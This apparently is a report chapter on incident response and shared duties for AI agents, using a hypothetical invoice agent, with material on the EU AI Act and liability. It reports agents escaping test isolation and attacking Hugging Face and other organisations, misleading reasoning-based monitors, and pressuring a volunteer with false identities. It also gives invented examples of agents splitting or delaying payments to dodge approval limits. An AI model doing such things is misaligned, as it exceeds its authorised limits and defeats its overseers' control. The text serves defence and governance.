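Retiring an agent can also cause failures. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's output. The invoice company may have a cash-forecasting program that reads the agent's payment queue. Once the agent stops, the program could treat an empty queue as a month with no bills. The action records show which people and systems sent the agent requests or read its results. The company should tell those people and the systems' owners before the shutdown. It should also redirect the mailbox, since suppliers will keep sending invoices to the old address.

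After a clerk has taken over any unpaid invoices and queued payments, the company can revoke the agent's credentials and remove it from the register. Someone should then try the old credentials on every system the agent used. If the payment tool still accepts one, the company has found a forgotten way into its account that a thief could use.

The records have to outlast the agent, because a supplier may dispute a payment long after the shutdown. The FDA's 2024 guidance notes that device makers had to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. The invoice company should choose a period that covers payment disputes and its legal duties, keep the records in a format people can read without the old software, and name someone to delete them when the period ends.

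## How should incidents be handled?

Once staff confirm that an alarm is real, they have to stop the harm, keep the evidence and tell the people affected, often before anyone knows what went wrong. The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 cover what to do when an agent exceeds its limits.

ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains that "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI, covers the same technologies, so the practices apply to current systems as well as far more capable future ones. They are still mainly for developers, and CISA particularly intends them for those working with unreleased agents that have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA.

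Operators can use the practices too, but have to adapt them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guidance on incidents. NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would probably suit the invoice company better.

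### Control incidents and near-misses

A *control incident* is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach explicit or implicit limits their operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. A *near-miss* is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. A control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a system, because the AI system itself causes the problem. The two overlap when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers.

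"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Actions caused by prompt injection or a hidden backdoor in the model therefore don't count as control incidents. This exclusion separates problems that need different fixes. If hidden text misled the invoice agent, the company has to find out who sent it and why it could influence a payment. If the agent broke a limit by itself while trying to finish its work, there is no attacker to find, and other copies of the agent may do the same.

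The table applies the definitions to four invented events.

| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent request a payment to a fraudster. | Cybersecurity incident |
| Without being told to, the agent delays half of a supplier's payments until Monday to avoid the weekly approval limit. | Control incident |
| The agent splits a €3,900 invoice into two payments to get under the €2,000 limit, and the payment tool refuses both. | Near-miss |
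| The agent misreads €150 as €1,500 and overpays. | Ordinary malfunction |

The company needs a plan for all four, since a supplier who hasn't received its money has the same problem whatever the cause.

### The ten practices

The first two columns summarise the practices, and the third gives a hypothetical version for the invoice company.

| Stage | Practice | Version for the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
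| Prepare | 1. Limit what agents can reach, and build ways to stop them. | Narrow access and a stop that works without the agent |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and managers ready. | A call list with deputies, a severity scale and two drills a year |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. | An alert if the agent opens the record of a made-up supplier |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors. | A staged false payment, to see whether the alert goes off |
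| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. | Copies of the logs, the instructions and the agent's memory |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity. | Agent suspended, payments held, credentials cancelled |
| Recover | 7. Check containment before restarting. | The same invoices run again in a copy of the system |
| Report | 8. Work with the parties affected. | Calls to the suppliers involved |
| Report | 9. Notify the government. | A list of legal reporting duties and deadlines, ready in advance |
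| Report | 10. Share information publicly. | A short account that other operators can learn from |

The made-up supplier in the third row is a *canary*, a decoy that an agent would have no reason to touch during a legitimate task. It can help operators detect that an agent has gone beyond its task, even in a way nobody predicted.

As part of preparing for incidents, senior managers should let a test or deployment start or resume only if they consider the risk acceptable. One assessment can cover many similar runs, so the head of accounts wouldn't need to give approval every working day.

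Monitors need tests because an agent can mislead them. After one of its models attacked real systems during an exercise, Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the attack. These monitors read the model's written reasoning, which led them to treat the systems as simulated. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the agencies suggest using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, to check each other. Like the AI payment reviewer discussed earlier, a monitor is also harder to mislead if it relies on information other than the agent's reasoning, such as network records.

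Rebuilding the agent's environment can conflict with preserving evidence, because an organisation that discards the computer after each task also discards whatever the agent left there. Staff should therefore cut the agent off first and copy the environment before they rebuild it. National Law Review reports that the agencies want developers to keep evidence as far as an investigation needs it, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the test environment and the actions that safeguards rejected. The invoice company rents its model and doesn't have the weights, so its contract should require the supplier to preserve the version in use.

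The agencies also recommend pausing agents similar to the one that caused the alarm and checking whether they took part or had the same weakness. A company with one agent for each of five subsidiaries would have to pause all five, which is expensive, so it should decide in advance how serious an incident must be to justify doing so.

Before restarting, the operator should rebuild the system from verified copies and check that the monitors, logs, permissions and shutdown work. It should also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The controls need to pass this test, but passing is weak evidence that they work, because a control designed around one incident may catch only that one. A company replaying an incident involving an invoice, for example, could repeat the test with a different supplier, amount and wording.

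Incidents during training pose an additional problem for developers, because a careless correction could reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. The agencies use the term "training-safe recovery" for a procedure that avoids both outcomes.

### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own brief investigation in August.

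OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet, and that isolation was the first thing to fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the agents got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An incident plan that assumed a single misbehaving agent would have been inadequate.

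Detection failed too. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, but OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its own agents were the likely source. Traffic on that scale between agents that were meant to be isolated should have been a strong signal, but it helps only if somebody is looking for it.

OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, so the shutdown came too late to limit it. An automatic stop might have helped, such as one that suspended every agent in the test as soon as any of them reached an outside address. It would have had to run outside the agents' environment, where they couldn't disable it.

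Operators normally notify victims. In this case, Hugging Face learned of the attack without OpenAI's help and disclosed it five days before OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July. During those five days, the source of the attack was not on the public record. An organisation in that position has to consider that the attacker could be a criminal or a foreign state, and may spend its time on the wrong precautions.

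### Does anyone know the agent's intent?

The security firm BeyondTrust objects that responders can't apply the exclusion for prompt injection in practice, because they rarely know an agent's intent when an incident occurs. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays this argument from an article that BeyondTrust sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer. Responders do have an identity, permissions and a record of actions, so the article advises asking first whose credentials the agent used. This advice suits BeyondTrust's business, since the firm sells identity security.

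The objection is still sound, because accounts of the Hugging Face attack differ on the agents' motive. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, while the article cites a report that they wanted solutions to problems they couldn't solve.

Anthropic revised its account of why its own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It discovered the break-ins when the Hugging Face breach led it to review its tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, including rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It acknowledged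 that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

A clerk should suspend an invoice agent, hold the queue and keep the records whether a fraudster misled the agent or it broke a limit by itself. She doesn't have to work out which happened, and she can't be expected to during the incident, since even the developer may need weeks of experiments to interpret its own model. The distinction matters later, when the company chooses a repair and reports what happened. Until the cause is established, the report should give it as "unknown".

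### What the people on the receiving end need

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for leaving affected outsiders without advice. Parnes is chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells help with security incidents, so he too has a commercial interest in the gap. The criticism is only partly fair. Under Practice 8, the agent's operator should notify every organisation whose systems the agent compromised, even if it wasn't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with its responders. But an outsider who is notified gets no comparable list of what to ask or do.

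The outsider may also wait a long time to be notified. In a case involving Australia's Medicare portal, Parnes counts 84 days between the access and the notice to Australia. An organisation that deletes its detailed logs after 90 days, as the invoice company does with the full text of its agent's work, would then have six days to copy the relevant records.

Such a delay consists of the time until the operator discovers the access and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July, but the earliest incident dated from April. At least 88 days therefore passed between that incident and the notices, nearly all of them before discovery. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing themselves.

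The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours. A deadline like that, counted from discovery, would barely have shortened the wait in Anthropic's case, and earlier detection would have helped much more. A deadline is still worthwhile because it prevents an operator from keeping quiet until its investigation is complete.

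Speed matters most when an agent has exposed passwords or keys. Lebanon24 describes a leak at OpenCode, a coding-agent service, that exposed some users' keys for other companies' AI models. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key can cancel it, usually at the request of the account holder, who may not know about the leak.

Suppose the invoice company later lets its agent fetch missing invoices from suppliers' websites. On one site, the agent uses a password it found in an old e-mail and opens other customers' invoices. The table, whose details are invented, shows what the company should tell the supplier.

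| Part of the notice | Example | What the supplier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, from 9:10 to 11:40 | Search the right logs before they expire |
| Identity | The account and network address the agent used | Separate the agent's activity from its customers' |
| Actions | Opened 14 invoices. The logs show no changes. | Check this, and tell the customers concerned |
| What remains | The password and copies of the invoices | Change the password and agree how to delete the copies |
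| Current state | Agent suspended at 11:45, its own credentials cancelled | Decide whether it needs to block anything |
| Still unknown | Why the agent used the password | Act without waiting for the explanation |
| Contact | A named person and a deputy, with phone numbers | Ask questions the same day |

The company can send this within hours, because none of it depends on knowing the root cause. The supplier should check the details against its own records, since the operator has reason to play down the damage and may not have found everything.

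Lawyers may delay the notice. National Law Review advises organisations to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings stay confidential in court. That is reasonable for an analysis of who was at fault, but the company should keep the timeline and the list of affected accounts in a separate document that it can send straight away.

An organisation that might receive incident reports should publish an address for them and have someone check it. It should also know how to cancel its own keys and keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are reported late. It shouldn't dismiss a strange report just because the sender blames an AI agent.

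### Six incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluations reported three incidents involving six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. Lebanon24 repeats BeyondTrust's observation about the review as a sign that such incidents are rare, but both mistake the six runs for six incidents.

The first search had missed a group of transcripts from runs with internet access. When Anthropic checked them, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further case of similar severity.

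The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a very different result in July. Agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In one run, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a shared software project. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

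| Search | Runs with unauthorised actions | Runs or transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 | About 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 | 122 | About 1 in 12 |

These rates differ greatly because the searches covered different things. The British institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's wider search included many transcripts from tasks unrelated to hacking, which lowered its rate without making any agent safer.

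None of the three rates predicts how often an agent in ordinary use will overstep its limits. The rate of 1 in 23,501, for example, comes from models that Anthropic had told to break into something. The invoice company tells its agent to match invoices, so it would be meaningless to apply that rate to its 1,800 invoices a week and expect a control incident about every 13 weeks.

The figures show that such incidents happen and that a search can miss some of them. A low rate per run can still mean serious harm when a developer carries out hundreds of thousands of runs. An operator can also learn from comparing its own rate over time if other conditions stay the same. If the payment tool refuses four split payments in 10,000 requests before a change to the instructions and 40 in 10,000 afterwards, the company should suspect the change.

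To compare organisations, readers need to know the conditions in which near-misses occurred as well as how many there were. Eurasia Review proposes that near-miss reports state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The company could add the agent's permissions and the number of similar runs. Without the number of runs, an organisation that looks hard for near-misses and reports them all will seem more dangerous than one that never looks.

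### Japan's approach

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), published nine months before the US practices, is for organisations that use AI, including small ones whose IT staff also handle security. It assumes that incidents are inevitable and builds on two capabilities. *Observability* is how well staff can follow the system's decisions, internal state and data while it runs. *Controllability* is how well they can contain its effects without stopping more than necessary.

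The institute combines the two into four situations. The examples are invented.

| | Staff can contain the problem | Staff can't contain the problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see what is happening** | Ideal: the company finds that one currency is affected and holds only those payments. | Limited control: a clerk watches wrong payments go out but has no authority to stop them. |
| **Staff can't see what is happening** | Limited observation: the company knows something is wrong and has to hold all 360 payments. | Unmanaged: money leaves, and nobody knows until suppliers complain. |

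This gives a manager a simple way to find the weakest part of a response plan. If the invoice company has a good stop but poor logs, it will hold hundreds of valid payments whenever something looks odd, and staff may become reluctant to use the stop. Better logs would help more than a faster stop. If a clerk can see the problem but can't act, the company should give her the authority to act before it buys another monitoring tool.

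Both approaches draw on NIST's SP 800-61, but they define incidents differently. The Japanese institute defines an AI incident as system behaviour that departs from ethical or safety standards in unexpected ways and exceeds the risk that society or the organisation tolerates. It expects staff to detect many of these as ordinary security incidents and recognise the role of AI later. An operator can use this definition before knowing whether an attacker was involved, and the definition could also cover an agent that unfairly rejects small suppliers' invoices. The US definition is more precise, which makes it better for comparing cases across developers.

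The Japanese approach gives much less help with practical steps. Japan's AI Safety Institute says in its summary that it isn't presenting a list of best practices, and it leaves detailed procedures to later documents. The company could use the four situations to decide what to improve and the American practices as a checklist for its drills.

The two differ more sharply on how far to trust AI during an incident. The Japanese institute envisages an AI system that judges the cause and extent of an incident and how to limit it. That could help when agents act faster than people can follow, but such a judge could fail as Anthropic's misled monitors did. The US agencies want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them. For now, the invoice company could let an AI judge suspend payments immediately but require a person to release them.

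## Who is responsible for which duties?

Suspending payments limits the damage from an incident, but somebody then has to fix the cause. The builder knows how the agent works, and the operator knows the setting it is used in. A hazard can go unnoticed when recognising it takes both kinds of knowledge.

Suppose the builder made the payment tool refuse a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number, as the earlier hazard analysis required. The builder assumed that suppliers never reuse a number. The clerks know that some suppliers start again from 1 every January, but nobody has told them about the rule. In January the tool rejects those suppliers' valid invoices as duplicates, and the suppliers go unpaid. The builder could have prevented this by telling the clerks what it had assumed.

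### What the builder and the operator need to tell each other

The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| From | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Intended use | Invoices of up to €2,000 from known suppliers |
| Builder | Assumptions | Suppliers never reuse an invoice number. |
| Builder | Known failures | The agent sometimes pays a credit note as if it were an invoice. |
| Builder | Update notices | A new model version arrives on 1 June, and the old one stays available until 1 July. |
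| Operator | Incidents and near-misses | The agent split a large invoice, and the payment tool refused both parts. |
| Operator | Changed conditions | The company has bought a Polish firm and expects more invoices in Polish. |

Assumptions are the hardest to pass on, because people rarely notice what they take for granted. The company could reveal some of them by giving the builder a full year of invoices to test with.

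Builders and operators both have reasons not to disclose problems. A builder that lists its product's failures may lose the sale. An operator that reports a near-miss mostly helps the builder's other customers, and may have to admit its own mistakes. Their contract should therefore require the builder to disclose failures and the operator to report near-misses.

### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues chose the 30 agents in their AI Agent Index from 95 candidates, keeping those that were sufficiently autonomous, prominent, publicly available and usable without programming skills. The sample had 12 chat applications with tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

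The researchers looked for 45 items of information about each agent, using public sources and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. They didn't test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but made substantive comments on only four of the 30.

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, for a total of 240 safety entries across the sample. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%).

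| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No documented way to stop the agent, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| A published safety report on the agent itself | 4 |

Safety reports on the agent itself matter because most of these agents run on another firm's model, and a report on the model alone doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions the builder added. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself.

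The business platforms, which most resemble the invoice agent, had the largest gaps, with information missing for 66% of their safety items, compared with 44% for chat applications. One of them, HubSpot's Breeze, lets customers build agents from templates. HubSpot reports that a security firm tried to break into the system, but gives neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues call an agent built this way a joint product of the platform and its customer. The platform can't anticipate everything customers will use the agent for, and they have no way to inspect the model.

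The index leaves out agents built for a single field, such as paying invoices. A builder may also tell a customer more under a confidentiality agreement than it publishes.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make much of this exchange compulsory for high-risk systems. An annex to the Act lists some high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants. AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products can also be high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed this second group to AI whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. That would include software that keeps a lift's doors from closing on someone, but not software that only shortens the wait.

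Paying invoices isn't on the list, so these duties wouldn't apply to the invoice company or its builder, but they are still a useful model for a contract. The Act's "provider" is roughly the builder, and its "deployer" is the operator.

The provider has to supply instructions, and the deployer has to follow them. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and necessary maintenance, including software updates. These duties would help with the duplicate invoice numbers only if the builder had realised that it was making an assumption.

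Providers and deployers share responsibility for *human oversight*. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page), the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, the conditions that call for intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

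The deployer must also keep any automatic *logs* under its control for at least six months. The invoice company deletes the full text of its agent's work after 90 days, which would probably be too soon if the agent were high-risk. The model supplier may hold further logs, although it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent. Those logs would be a matter for the written agreement that the European Commission's *Article 25* page describes. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider of a high-risk system needs from its suppliers of models, tools and other parts.

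A deployer that identifies a *serious incident* must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must stop using the system.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they may have to comply before the standards are finished if these are late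 again.

### When an operator becomes a provider

An operator takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. Suppose a manager at the invoice company notices that the agent's records show how long each clerk spends on approvals, and asks the agent to score the clerks' performance. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so the company would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to carry out a conformity assessment, affix a CE marking and take corrective action when something goes wrong, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out.

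The original builder would normally have to help by sharing technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a builder that sold a payment tool and never agreed to support staff monitoring, but it could leave the company with a provider's duties and too little information to fulfil them. The company should therefore check the builder's terms before it gives the agent a new purpose.

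It is less clear what counts as a substantial modification, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that it also isn't always clear which firm has to comply when one fine-tunes another's general-purpose model. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating the modifier as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A builder that fine-tunes a rented model on a few thousand invoices would use far less.

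### Machines and vehicles

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as warehouse robots. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, but here too an operator takes them on if it changes a machine, physically or digitally, in a way that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates enough new risk to require extra protective measures. A warehouse operator that reprograms its robots to drive faster near people could legally become their manufacturer.

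The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct reach of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should then not need two separate assessments. The explanatory page *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the articles that the Commission must carry over. They cover design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, which are mainly the provider's work. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, isn't on the list, so a company that runs such machinery will probably have to rely more on workplace-safety law.

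The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named organisation responsible for each authorised vehicle. This *authorised self-driving entity*, such as the manufacturer or software developer, must make sure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for driving itself. A licensed operator has further duties when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. A person who is in charge can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when the vehicle signals them to. The Act also makes it an offence for these organisations to withhold certain safety information from the authorities.

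This arrangement gives regulators somebody to approach before anyone knows which part failed. It also reduces the risk that the nearest person takes all the blame. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they didn't charge Uber. (The British immunity wouldn't have protected her, because it covers only authorised vehicles and hers was a test car.)

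Nobody authorises invoice agents, but the company could apply the same idea by naming one firm in its contract to lead the investigation of any wrong payment, whoever turns out to be at fault.

### The Air Canada chatbot

A customer who suffers a loss will usually turn to the operator. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the site ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

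Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

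The ruling has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the analysis rather superficial. Air Canada didn't explain its main argument or produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared defendant might do better. The case also involved a chatbot that gave wrong information rather than one that took an action, and the tribunal didn't consider whether the airline could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot. But a court seems unlikely to accept that a company can avoid liability by blaming its own software.

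Suppose the invoice agent tells a small supplier that its money will arrive on Friday, and the supplier takes out an expensive loan when the payment is late. The supplier could make a similar argument against the company. The company could then claim from the builder, but only as far as their contract allows. If the contract caps the builder's liability at a year's fees, say €20,000, and the agent causes losses of €80,000, the company bears the other €60,000.

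### Can voluntary guidance become the measure of reasonable care?

The tribunal didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved, and it cited no AI guidance. Future claimants may well cite guidance such as that from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, even though it has no legal force.

They would have a good argument. Guidance can show that a risk was known and that a practical precaution existed. American judges sometimes treat it as negligent to omit a precaution whose cost B is lower than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

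B < P × L.

Suppose cancelling a retired agent's credentials takes €50 of staff time, and leaving them active creates a 1% chance that a thief copies suppliers' bank details and costs the suppliers €50,000. The expected loss is €500, ten times the cost of the precaution. If six national agencies had recommended the precaution, a company that skipped it could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it.

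Legislators can also create the link themselves. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against some data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

The argument against treating the agencies' guidance as a legal minimum is that they didn't write it as one. The guidance contains more than 100 unranked practices, and a small firm may have good reasons to skip some. If its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks became a legal duty, it would rule out uses that Singapore's framework permits. Agencies might also publish vaguer advice if a court could turn any recommendation into an obligation.

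A fixed list could also protect careless firms if following it were a complete defence. US courts have long resisted accepting compliance with industry custom as such a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

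Courts will probably treat guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, not as its definition. A cheap and specific practice, such as cancelling old credentials, should count for more than a general call for oversight. If a company rejects a recommendation, it can prepare by recording why and what it does instead. A poor reason could help a claimant, but writing it down gives others in the company a chance to notice the problem.

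### Duties for the invoice agent

In this hypothetical division, the reviewer is the clerk who checks held payments.

| Duty | Model supplier | Builder | Operator | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | States what the model is unsuitable for | Enforces limits in the payment tool | Keeps the agent to its intended use | Reports invoices that don't belong |
| Access | Protects the data it receives | Makes narrow access possible | Grants and cancels access | Uses only her own account |
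| Approval | None | Shows the evidence for each payment | Provides time, training and authority | Releases or rejects each payment |
| Logs | Records which model version ran | Makes the tools write the logs | Keeps them for the agreed period | Records her reasons |
| **Testing the whole agent after a model update (often unassigned)** | Gives notice and keeps the old version available | Runs the agreed tests | Supplies recent invoices and approves live use | Checks extra payments afterwards |
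| Incidents | Preserves the version involved | Finds the cause and warns other customers | Stops the agent and tells those affected | Raises the alarm |

The reviewer should answer for careless decisions, but not for conditions she can't change. If the company gives her 90 seconds for a check that takes three minutes, it is responsible for the payments she misses.

Contracts can easily leave the marked duty unassigned because each firm may think another is doing it. The model supplier tests the new model without the company's tools. The builder may test only its own software, and the company sees that invoices are still going through. Staufer and colleagues found few published evaluations of whole agents rather than their underlying models, which suggests the gap is common.

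The contract could require the builder to repeat the agreed tests within ten working days of an update notice and to keep the old version running until the head of accounts approves the new one. The builder can promise this only if the model supplier keeps the old version available that long, so the builder needs a matching term in its contract with the supplier.
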